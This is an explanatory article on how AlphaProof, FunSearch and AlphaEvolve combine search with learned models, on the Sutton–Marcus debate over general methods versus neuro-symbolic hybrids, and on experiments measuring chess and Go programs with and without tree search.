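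In the first stage, Gemini writes variants of the target problem, using examples from a collection of 791 pairs of problems and variants. It may simplify the problem, generalise it, propose a useful intermediate result or look for an analogy. For the 2020 Olympiad problem, a simpler variant might have only two numbers, a ≥ b > 0 with a + b = 1, and ask for a proof that (a + 2b) · aᵃ · bᵇ is less than 1. Another program systematically changes the assumptions and goals. Promising variants become the starting points for new ones, for up to 15 rounds. This stage is an evolutionary search that produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each target.

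In the second stage, a copy of the trained network goes through the usual loop of search and learning, using only the target and its variants. The limit for each statement starts at 125 simulations and doubles after each failure. As the copy proves easier variants, it learns tactics that may help with harder ones. The system stops working on the variants once it has proved the target.

AlphaProof used this method for all three of the problems it solved at the 2024 Olympiad, and each took two to three days. These problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini first proposed 500 candidate answers for each problem, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It eliminated 99 percent of the wrong answers for Problem 1 and 98 percent for Problem 2, but only 7 percent for Problem 6, the hardest in the contest.

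### How FunSearch evolves one function

FunSearch looks for a program that constructs a good answer. Its best-known application is the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with no three on a line. Each point is a list of coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different.

*Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) describes three functions in FunSearch's setup: "solve" constructs an answer, "evaluate" scores it, and "priority" guides the construction. Only "priority" evolves. A simplified version for cap sets looks like this:

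```
def solve(n):
    cap = []
    for point in sorted(grid(n), key=priority, reverse=True):
        if not makes_line(cap, point):
            cap.append(point)
    return cap

def priority(point):
    return 0
```

The "solve" function goes through the points from highest to lowest priority and keeps each one that does not complete a line, so even a poor priority function gives a valid cap set. The "evaluate" function would then check the set and return its size as a score for the search to improve.

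With three coordinates, the grid has 27 points. The starting function gives them all the same priority, so "solve" goes through them in numerical order and keeps the eight points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The largest possible cap set has nine. Suppose the language model rewrites "priority" to return 1 when x² + y² − z is divisible by 3, and 0 otherwise. Nine points meet this condition and no three form a line, so "solve" keeps them all and the score rises from 8 to 9. With eight coordinates there are 6,561 points, and a short formula is much easier to find and improve than a list of hundreds of points.

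*FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023) describes the loop that produces these rewrites. The system prompts a language model, Google's PaLM 2, with some of the better programs it has stored, and the model writes a new version. The evaluator runs the new version, and the system discards programs that fail and stores the good ones for later prompts.

FunSearch divides its programs among "islands" that evolve separately. This gives unusual approaches time to develop before descendants of an early success can crowd them out. From time to time, FunSearch clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts them with programs from the other half.

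People also contributed during the cap set work. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that some of the evolved code gave the same priority to points that differed only by a cyclic shift of their coordinates. The team checked and found that the resulting object, an "admissible set" used to build large cap sets, had the same symmetry. They then restricted FunSearch to symmetric sets, which shrank the search and led to better results.

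*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) doubts that the language model understood the cap set problem. It notes that the loop had to run millions of times before the model produced a successful function. It also argues that there may be simple priority functions that this method would never find. The number of attempts shows that the model could not solve the problem alone, but the model's knowledge may still have mattered, since random changes to the code might have needed far more attempts.

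### One program's path through AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve extends the same loop from one short function to whole files, in any programming language. According to Google DeepMind, FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python and needed millions of samples from its language model, whereas AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of samples. AlphaEvolve's evaluations can also run for hours on many machines, while FunSearch's had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor.

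The user provides a complete starting program, which can be crude, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes the evaluator. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* describes a similar arrangement for the commercial version, in which the service supplies the language models, program database and prompt sampler, and the customer has to build the evaluator.

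Google DeepMind illustrates the cycle with a program that trains a network to classify images. The database first selects a parent program to improve. This program's network has three main blocks of layers and classifies 86.2 percent of images correctly. The database also selects other programs as inspiration, including a simpler one with 79.6 percent accuracy.

The prompt sampler then combines the code and scores of these programs with instructions for the language model. It can add equations, research papers or other background from the user, and change the wording at random to get more varied suggestions. A language model can also write extra instructions, which evolve in a separate database.

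Next, the prompt goes to one of two Gemini models. The faster one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produces many suggestions, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro contributes occasional better ones. In the example, the model proposes doubling the number of blocks to six and changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. It returns these changes as diffs, which are edits that pair an exact passage of the old code with its replacement. In standard notation, the second edit is:

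```
- return optax.adam(learning_rate)
+ return optax.adamw(learning_rate, weight_decay=1e-4)
```

AlphaEvolve applies both edits to the parent to create a child program and sends it to the evaluators. The evaluators can form a cascade, with a small, quick test first and harder tests later. AlphaEvolve drops a child that crashes or does badly in the first test, which saves a lot of computation when a full evaluation takes up to 100 hours of computer time. A separate language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity.

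Finally, the database stores the child with its scores, and the child can become a parent or an inspiration in a later cycle. The database combines islands with a method based on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each of many types. A program with a modest overall score can therefore survive if it is the best of an unusual type. In one case, AlphaEvolve needed 15 edits to turn a standard program for finding ways to multiply matrices into a much better one.

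For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that themselves search for a construction. Each new program starts with the best construction found so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs tend to make large gains from a crude start, and later ones specialise in small refinements. The final construction may come from several programs run in succession, none of which could have produced it from scratch.

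### Comparison with AlphaZero

| | AlphaZero | AlphaProof | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The opening position | A formal statement | A seed program | A user's program |
| One step | A legal move | A tactic | A new version of one function | A set of edits, or a full rewrite |
| Policy | Network's move probabilities | Tactics the network writes | Language model, shown earlier programs | Gemini models, with a longer prompt |
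| Value | Network's estimate of the result | Network's estimate of the steps left | No learned estimate; the score of a finished program | The same, with early tests as a rough guide |
| Simulator | The rules of the game | Lean | A computer that runs the program | The same, sometimes with a simulator of the task |
| Search | Tree of moves | Tree of tactics, with splits | Islands of programs | Islands, plus the best program of each type |
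| Does the loop train the network? | Yes, on the search's visit shares | Yes, on the proofs it finds | No | No |

The systems differ most in how they assign value. AlphaZero and AlphaProof have to judge unfinished games and proofs, so they use a network to predict how these will turn out. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, every candidate is a complete program, so the evaluator can score it directly. But the score doesn't measure whether the program will lead to a better one. A low-scoring program with a new idea may be a better parent than a high-scoring one that no edit can improve. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have no network to predict which programs will make good parents, so they rely on islands and varied prompts to keep low-scoring programs with new ideas in use.

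The language model that serves as the policy in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve is fixed, but its suggestions can still improve during a run because its prompts contain better and better programs. That improvement doesn't carry over to a new problem. AlphaZero and AlphaProof store what they learn from searching in their weights, so they can use it in later searches.

The language model used in evolutionary search can also be trained. Google DeepMind suggested training the next generation of language models on AlphaEvolve's results, which would resemble AlphaZero's loop but run much more slowly. Other researchers have since trained models during the search. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes two such systems, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover. TTT-Discover also uses PUCT, the type of selection formula in AlphaZero's search, to choose which earlier candidates to build on. *PACEvolve++* (2026)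 points out that evolutionary search already produces the data such training needs, because each attempt gets a score. Training a large model for every problem takes a lot of compute, so *Evolving in Thought Space* trains only a small model that writes advice, while a stronger model with fixed weights writes the code.

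## Whether the designs count as general methods or as symbolic hybrids

In all eight systems, people wrote the search procedure, and training produced most of the judgement that guides it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, barely disagree about how AlphaZero works, but they classify it differently. Sutton regards search as a general method, so he counts AlphaZero as a success for general methods. Marcus counts it as a hybrid because he regards a search tree as a symbolic structure that people built in.

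### Sutton's evidence from four fields

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods that build in human understanding. He thought researchers kept choosing the second kind because they worked as if computing power were fixed, which makes expert knowledge look like the only way to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, computing gets far cheaper, and programs that can use more of it overtake those that rely on experts.

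His first example was chess, where the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later. Researchers had tried to use knowledge of the game to avoid searching, but they succeeded only with large-scale search and values learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied on such knowledge even less. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes with networks that build in little beyond convolution, which applies one small filter across the whole image.

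Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit, so AlphaZero's tree search supports his argument. He objected to building people's discoveries into AI systems, including their ways of thinking about space, objects and symmetries. By that standard, DeepMind was right to remove AlphaGo's hand-made ladder features and AlphaGo Zero's use of rotated boards.

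The chess example is less clear than Sutton made it. In notes on the essay, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen points out that the 1997 machine, Deep Blue, examined about 200 million positions per second but judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. One feature raised the value of a rook blocked by a pawn that might soon capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's designers said this feature was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid and guesses, without claiming evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost to it on the computers of 1997. He also objects that Sutton said general methods win "ultimately" without saying whether that means five years or a hundred.

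### Marcus's four variables

A year before Sutton's essay, Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, had examined the same programs and drawn nearly the opposite moral. He treated the abilities of any mind or machine as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats for representing things, k for innate knowledge, and e for experience. For a machine, "innate" means present before training starts. A true blank slate would have no r or k, and its a would do little more than adjust weights in response to rewards. Marcus noted that a can never be zero. Every learning algorithm generalises in some particular way, and the No Free Lunch theorem shows that no algorithm is best for all problems.

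He then went through AlphaGo Zero and found something under every heading:

| Variable | What Marcus found in AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|
| a, algorithms | The tree search procedure, and the sampling of rotated and reflected boards |
| r, representations | The search tree, the structure of the board, the rules of Go |
| k, knowledge | The equivalence of rotated and reflected positions, which the sampling relies on |
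| e, experience | Games of self-play |

Marcus also counted convolution as built in. He called the whole design "a deeply structured hybrid" and said it was close to the kind he had been advocating.

Marcus compared AlphaGo with an earlier DeepMind program that learned Atari video games from the screen, the score and a list of joystick moves. That program had no game rules, no representations designed for a particular game, no extra training data made from symmetries and no tree search. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried it on Go, failed, and not reported the result. If so, he reasoned, some of AlphaGo's strength came from its extra built-in structure.

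The failed trial is a guess, and even if it happened, the two programs differed in too many ways for the comparison to show which built-in part mattered. Marcus thought it indisputable that DeepMind had removed less human knowledge than it claimed, but he called his other argument, that the built-in parts explain the success, weaker.

He also predicted that a system able to play both video games and board games would probably need more innate machinery than either existing program. This was about half right. Within two years, MuZero played both with the same algorithm. It needed more machinery than the Atari program, including a tree search and a learned model, but less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero.

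DeepMind's reliance on search trees doesn't support the claim that children need innate machinery for tree structures to learn language. Marcus and other nativists, who think much of the mind is inborn, have long made this claim, and he took the search trees as fresh evidence for it. But a search tree records moves and visit counts, while a sentence's tree groups words into phrases, so a program can need the first even if children don't need innate machinery for the second. Marcus himself thought that people probably learn to look ahead in games.

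### "Tabula rasa" and "neuro-symbolic"

Both sides could cite DeepMind's own wording. The AlphaGo Zero paper described the program as starting "tabula rasa" (from a blank slate), and its title included the phrase "without human knowledge". That phrase fits the network but not the program as a whole, so Marcus was right about the headline claim. But his list of built-in parts did not expose anything hidden, because the paper itself had listed the knowledge of Go that its designers supplied.

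Six years later the laboratory used the opposite label for AlphaGeometry, whose second version was paired with AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) quotes the laboratory's description of AlphaGeometry as "a neuro-symbolic system" made up of a language model and a symbolic deduction engine. The language model proposes extra points and lines for a diagram, and the engine derives what follows from them. Davis and Marcus (2025) write in *AlphaGeometry2* that people have been building engines of this kind since the late 1950s. The second version added a sophisticated hand-coded algorithm for drawing diagrams that satisfy a problem's conditions.

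Davis and Marcus distinguished between hybrids, writing that AlphaGeometry2, unlike AlphaZero, was nowhere close to a single general-purpose learning architecture. It solved 42 of 50 past Olympiad geometry problems, but its formal language could not express many geometry questions that good school students find easy. AlphaZero's programmed search has no such built-in limit because it contains nothing specific to chess or Go.

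AlphaProof falls between a general method and a symbolic hybrid. Hubert and colleagues call it an "AlphaZero-inspired" agent, and Hassabis calls it the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. Marcus classes it as neurosymbolic because it joins a language model to Lean, a symbolic program. All three descriptions are accurate. By Sutton's standard, though, AlphaProof is a step back from AlphaZero, because it relies on human-written mathematics in Mathlib and the "nlinarith" tactic.

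Marcus also used AlphaProof to argue against two leading neural network researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. LeCun had argued that logic is discrete and therefore incompatible with learning by gradients, the small weight adjustments that training calculates. AlphaProof avoids this problem without solving it, because its network learns only from finished proofs, much as AlphaZero's learns from finished searches, and so training never needs a gradient through Lean. LeCun's objection therefore applies only to logic inside a network, and Lean is a separate program.

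Marcus criticized the use of people to translate the Olympiad problems into formal language, calling it "a kind of cheat on the input". Davis and Marcus made the same complaint about AlphaGeometry2. An automatic translator managed only 30 of the 50 problems, so a fully automatic system would have solved at most 60 percent, compared with the reported 84 percent. The complaint is fair as a point about autonomy, but it is weak evidence about where the ability to prove theorems comes from, because a correct translation supplies the problem and not the proof.

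### Whether a general method is also human knowledge

Sutton's supporters can answer Marcus that tree search hardly conflicts with the aim of avoiding built-in knowledge of a subject. AlphaZero's selection formula works in chess, shogi and Go, and with some changes in Atari games and Lean, whereas a chess program's opening book, a stored list of good first moves, is useless in shogi.

Marcus can accept all of that, because a search tree, with its separate positions and discrete moves, is equally symbolic whether it is used for one game or fifty. Programmers also built in the tree search, which no network in the AlphaGo line discovered.

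The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a more awkward objection for Sutton a week after the essay appeared. In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks (2019) argued that deep learning changes where human ingenuity is needed but doesn't reduce the need for it. People no longer program facts about a subject, but they design a network for each problem, assemble its training data and decide how to train it. His main example was convolution. Without it, a network could perhaps learn that an object remains the same object when it moves across a picture, but he estimated that training would then take many times more computation. Marcus makes a similar point about LeCun, who introduced convolution in 1989 to build prior knowledge into a network and later argued that AI needs almost none.

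Building DeepMind's systems involved many decisions of the kind Brooks describes, such as giving MuZero 100 positions as input in chess and using a 200th root in AlphaProof's selection formula. Marcus notes that the AlphaGo Zero team included Fan Hui, a European Go champion, and ten people who had worked on AlphaGo.

Sutton has since said that he never opposed clever design. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he says AI needs "fancy algorithms", as long as they improve with more computation and not with more human input. This answers Brooks only in part. People had to design the selection formula once, and other systems have reused it for years, but AlphaEvolve usually needs its user to supply a new evaluator for every problem. If Brooks is right that the total cost matters, the human work each new problem takes is a useful measure of a design's generality.

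Nielsen also quotes Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher, who thought the bitter lesson applied mainly where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Rezende attributed the rapid progress of networks in particle physics and protein folding to the exact symmetries that researchers had built into them. Go fits this view poorly, because its symmetries are just as exact and AlphaZero did well without using them.

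### Language models and learning from experience

FunSearch, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve all depend on language models, which learned first from human-written text and code. Many researchers cite Sutton's essay as a reason to build larger language models, but Sutton himself is doubtful. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that language models were both a positive and a negative example, since training on the internet allowed enormous scaling but the internet is finite.

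David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, holds a similar view. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) presented AlphaProof as an early sign of the shift they expect toward learning from experience. AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with Lean. Silver and Sutton acknowledged that earlier agents like AlphaZero had never moved beyond simulators with exact rewards to open-ended problems in the real world, and that language models had become far more general by learning from people. But they argued that, in the move to language models, researchers had lost a program's ability to discover things for itself.

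Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on this idea. Fortune (2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed round to date. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel and says that the attempt to reach superintelligence through language models will fail. He argues that a language model released into a world that believed the Earth was flat would go on believing it unless it could interact with the world. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, gives a related argument for learning without human judges. If human experts had graded AlphaGo's moves, they might have trained it not to play move 37.

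The argument about move 37 is strong where something other than a person decides who wins. It is weaker against starting from human text, because a model can start there and then learn from a verifier, as AlphaProof did. Patel raised this with Sutton, noting that language models trained with rewards had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics was different because a program can compute the consequences of its assumptions, but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

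Sutton and Silver differ on how to get there. Silver told WIRED that he plans to put agents inside simulations. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that any simulation is microscopic compared with the world, and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, added that agents should learn from simulators they make themselves. Sutton also said that the field had no examples of a program that learns a model and then plans with it. AlphaGo and Lean-based provers are given their models, but MuZero is a clear counterexample because it learns its model and plans with it. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered itself, is easier to defend. MuZero's model predicts ahead only one action at a time and has no abstraction like "take a flight to another city".

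Sutton and Silver object to people deciding in advance what an agent's symbols and world models contain, but not to symbols themselves. In their joint paper, they suggest that an agent could learn ways of thinking more efficient than human language, and they list symbolic computation among the possibilities. They also want agents to plan with models of the world.

In March 2026, Hassabis forecast a combination of Gemini, AlphaGo's search and specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. This forecast can also be read both ways. Marcus could call the combination a hybrid with several separate parts. Sutton could point out that search is one of his two general methods, though he might like the specialised tools less. Hassabis also says that the latest Gemini models already use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He doesn't say whether these run as a programmed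 search around the model or have become part of the model's own reasoning, and the dispute depends on which it is.

### Where the disagreement is about words

*Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of the field, defines symbolic approaches as those based on explicit symbol manipulation. This definition concerns the form of a component, whereas Sutton's criterion concerns how much it contains about a particular subject. Applied to the same parts, the two give different results:

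| Part | Specific to one subject? | Explicit symbols? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue's chess features | Yes | Yes |
| Mathlib and "nlinarith" | Yes | Yes |
| Lean's kernel | Partly: mathematics and programs | Yes |
| Monte Carlo tree search | No | Yes |
| Convolution | Partly: grids and images | No |
| The rule for adjusting weights | No | No |

Tree search is both general and symbolic, so Sutton and Marcus can each cite AlphaZero in support of their views without making a factual mistake. They also use the word "symbolic" differently. Sutton told Patel that search and learning had "totally won" against symbolic methods, by which he meant methods that rely on human knowledge, while Marcus counts search itself as symbolic.

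The word "neuro-symbolic" can also become too broad to be useful. If it covers any network that works with explicit symbols, it includes a chatbot that calls a calculator, and the claim that the future is neuro-symbolic is almost bound to come true. Belle and Marcus (2026) acknowledge in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that the approach is a "broad church". They argue more specifically that scaling alone will not be enough, and that hybrids are the most promising way to combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, especially where people need structured knowledge, explanations and trust.

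### What each reading predicts

The factual question is what happens to the programmed parts as computation grows. Some would remain on either reading, because someone has to define success. Go needs a rule for who has won, and AlphaProof needs a formal statement to prove. Silver and Sutton expect even this human contribution to shrink. In their example, a user asks to get fitter, and a learned reward function turns this into a score based on heart rate, sleep and steps.

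On Sutton's reading, built-in knowledge of a subject should help at first, then matter less, and eventually get in the way, while search and learning continue to improve results. Marcus expects systems to need more built-in parts as they take on more kinds of task. In 2018 he expected these to include tree search for board games, operations on syntactic trees for language, geometric primitives for three-dimensional scenes, and a theory of other minds for forming coalitions. He had earlier proposed ten innate elements for AI, including causality and representations of objects, and LeCun replied in a public debate that none of them needed to be innate. Some supporters of larger language models go further than Sutton and expect the separate search procedure to disappear too, once networks have learned to do its work.

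The game-playing systems fit Sutton's prediction best. From AlphaGo to MuZero, the designers removed more and more built-in knowledge but kept the tree search. Language models are evidence against Marcus, because they became fluent without any programmed operations on syntactic trees. Sutton told Patel that this success had surprised him too. The mathematical systems count against Sutton's prediction, because AlphaProof contains more human-written machinery than AlphaZero did. But AlphaProof is both later and built for a different subject, so the comparison can't show whether the need for such machinery grows or shrinks with computation.

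A fairer test would keep the subject fixed and measure the effect of removing one part at several levels of computing power. Suppose a set of hand-written geometry rules lets a prover solve 20 more problems out of 100 at the lowest level, 8 more with ten times as much computing power, and 1 more with a hundred times as much. That would support Sutton. If the gain stayed at 20 at all three levels, Marcus's reading would look better. Removing tree search instead would not distinguish their views, because both expect search to keep helping, but it would test the view that networks can absorb search.

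The result would also depend on who writes the parts. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve produce programs, which are as symbolic as anything in Lean, but a language model writes most of the code. If future agents write most of their own search procedures and tools, explicit symbols could make up a larger share of each agent even as people write less of it. Marcus would then be right that these systems use symbolic machinery, and Sutton would be right that most of it need not come from people.

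Sutton's and Marcus's claims are both hard to refute. Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70. Marcus wrote in 2024 that there can be no path to artificial general intelligence without neurosymbolic AI. A single general agent trained end to end would disprove this. But if that agent turned out to manipulate symbols somewhere in its weights, Marcus could still count it as neurosymbolic, unless the claim is limited in advance to symbolic machinery that people programmed.

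## Experiments that remove search from game-playing systems

If a network can learn what a search finds, a program should play almost as well without search. Silver and colleagues tested this with AlphaGo Zero by having the network from the version trained for 40 days play whichever move it rated most probable. They entered it in a tournament with the full program and three earlier versions of AlphaGo, allowing five seconds per move.

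| Player | Elo rating | Search during play | Search during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 | Yes | For the value network |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 | No | Yes |

Removing search lowered AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating by 2,130 points. By the Elo formula, a player that far behind would win about one game in 200,000. Testing this directly would take too many games, so the figure depends on games against players of intermediate strength. The network alone was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, so it would be expected to win about three games in eight against it. AlphaGo Fan used 176 graphics processors for its search, whereas the network evaluated each position once.

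This test removed search from play, but the network had still learned from search. It was trained to predict the share of visits each move received in AlphaGo Zero's own searches. The 40-day run played 29 million games, or nearly six billion searches at 200 moves a game. AlphaGo Fan's networks, by contrast, learned without search, and it searched only during play. AlphaGo Fan and the network playing without search reached almost the same rating, but they also differed in network design, human training data and hand-made features, so the comparison can't show that search is equally useful in training and in play.

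Silver and colleagues also varied the network while keeping AlphaGo Zero's search. They trained four networks on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. AlphaGo Lee had used plain convolutional layers. Replacing them with residual layers, in which each block adds a correction to its input, raised the rating by over 600 points. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. The merged network was slightly worse at predicting professional moves but better at predicting who would win. It also needed less computation, though the researchers thought the main benefit came from using the same layers for both predictions.

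### Separating search in learning from search in play

A later experiment on MuZero removed search from training as well. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three uses of the search. It produces the targets the policy learns to match. It also chooses the moves in training games, which determines the situations the network learns from, and the moves the finished agent plays.

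"On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning" tested versions of MuZero on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small maze game called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board, and three simulated control problems. Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0 percent and the full MuZero gets 100 percent.

| Version | Source of policy targets | Moves in training | Moves in the final test | Median score |
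|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step of look-ahead | Network | Network | 46.7% |
| Data | One step of look-ahead | Search | Network | 66.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Network | Network | 68.5% |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Search | Network | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Search | Search | 100% |

Using search throughout training raised the median from 46.7 to 90.3 percent, while using it in the final test added less than 10 points. Only 9-by-9 Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent must swing a two-jointed pendulum upright, gained strongly from search in the final test. The large drop in AlphaGo Zero's rating without search may therefore be due more to Go than to how trained agents behave in general.

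Sokoban, Go and a running task called Cheetah gained more from the better training targets that search produced, while the other five tasks gained more from its better moves, which took the agent into more useful situations during training. Either way, search has to add information the network doesn't already have. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that low-compute searches that mostly repeat the network's first choice of move can produce many training positions but little new information about which moves are good.

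When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to a depth of two steps during training, the resulting networks still did reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. Below the first level of the tree, balancing the search between promising and neglected moves made a difference only in Go.

More search in the final test sometimes lowered scores. The median score fell by 4.7 points with 625 simulations per move, compared with 10 to 50 in the standard agents tested. Errors in MuZero's learned model may have built up over long imagined sequences, but replacing the model with the exact simulator improved the median by only about 2 points.

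In Sokoban, breadth-first search did much worse than following the policy with no search, even with the exact simulator. Breadth-first search tries every move without using the policy to choose among them. Sokoban has five possible actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one and pick the one that leads to the highest value. The researchers' explanation was that the value estimates were less reliable after moves the policy would rarely choose. Breadth-first search examines those moves anyway, while MuZero's normal search mostly avoids them because the policy guides it. The result shows how much the search relies on the network, whereas AlphaGo Zero's test measured the reverse.

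The exact simulator also helped Minipacman agents in mazes unlike those they had trained on, especially agents that had seen few mazes. But their scores levelled off well below those of an agent trained on the new mazes.

### Chess networks that play without search

Researchers have also built chess programs that don't use tree search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took the positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This gave them 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

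The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 in blitz (fast chess) against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move solved 95.6 percent.

The program still used some search when it played. It had no memory of earlier moves, so in a winning position it could switch between ways to win and never finish. When the network gave all of its top five moves more than a 99 percent chance of winning, Stockfish checked the position. If Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice among the five. This help affected only games that were nearly won, but finishing won games is part of playing strength. The program also checked whether its next move would cause a draw by repetition.

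The same study tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, with and without search. It ran a single tournament, so these ratings can be compared with each other:

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network, one move ahead | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Removing the tree search lowered ratings by 440 to 693 points. Leela's value network, looking only one move ahead, came within 52 points of AlphaZero with its full search. A better network can therefore replace much of an older program's search, but adding search still raised Leela's rating by 440 points.

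Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, reduced the computation needed to play without search. Their largest network, Chessformer, runs once to choose a move, rather than once for each legal move. It was rated 2,347, slightly above the 2,299 that Ruoss and colleagues' largest network had in their tournament, and used about a thirtieth of the computation. Much of the reduction came from a way of representing positions that lets the network learn how any two squares relate in chess, however far apart.

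### Removed, or stored in the weights

These players do little or no searching during a game, but search programs produced their training data. Stockfish ran for the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor to produce Ruoss and colleagues' evaluations. Monroe and Chalmers used 500 million games from an earlier Leela-style training run, which examined 600 positions for every move. At about 200 positions per game, the run examined about 60 trillion positions to produce those games. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes another searchless network, trained with Stockfish 17 as the teacher.

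The networks' weights contain a method for estimating what a search would conclude, not simply a store of answers. Only 1.33 percent of the starting positions in Ruoss and colleagues' puzzle test had appeared in the training data, and almost every new game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. "Amortized" in the paper's title means that a large computation during training reduces the computation needed for each later decision. The method loses some strength, as the network rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that had produced its training data when both played in the tournament.

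A network that has learned by imitating a search could keep learning without one. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) gave two reasons in *Beyond Search-Imitation* why this might help. First, the move a search visits most is not always the best one for a player that can't search afterwards. Second, the network had learned from positions in games between strong players that search, and it reaches different positions when it plays without search. They trained a Chessformer network further by self-play with no tree search, rewarding wins and draws.

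After about 2,000 training steps, puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent and success at finding checkmate in four moves rose from 77 to 81 percent. Playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. These gains still depended on earlier searches, because the training method penalised the network for abandoning moves that the original, search-trained network rated as promising. Without any such penalty, the network settled on a single line of play. Training also did not recover any solution to which the original network had given less than about a 5 percent chance. Because the run was short and started from a strong network, it is weak evidence about how well a network could play without ever learning from a search.

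Miłosz and colleagues also found that puzzles are a poor substitute for games when measuring strength. A version trained only on puzzles improved the most at solving them but lost about 260 Elo points.

Leading chess programs still search, and the architecture that reduced the computation needed for searchless play has also improved one of them. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a newer version of that architecture to Leela raised its strength by more than 100 points and led to tournament wins over Stockfish.

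### Why the ratings don't line up

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) gives Stockfish's rating as 3,652 and Leela's as 3,444 on 19 April 2026, from a list of games between computers. It also gives the searchless network's rating of 2,895, but that number is on a different scale, so the difference of about 550 points from Leela's rating doesn't measure the gap in strength between them.

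Elo ratings describe only how players in one group score against each other, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change the predicted scores. On Lichess, the same searchless network was rated 2,895 against people and 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost positions while programs play on, because the two groups rarely meet, and because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely.

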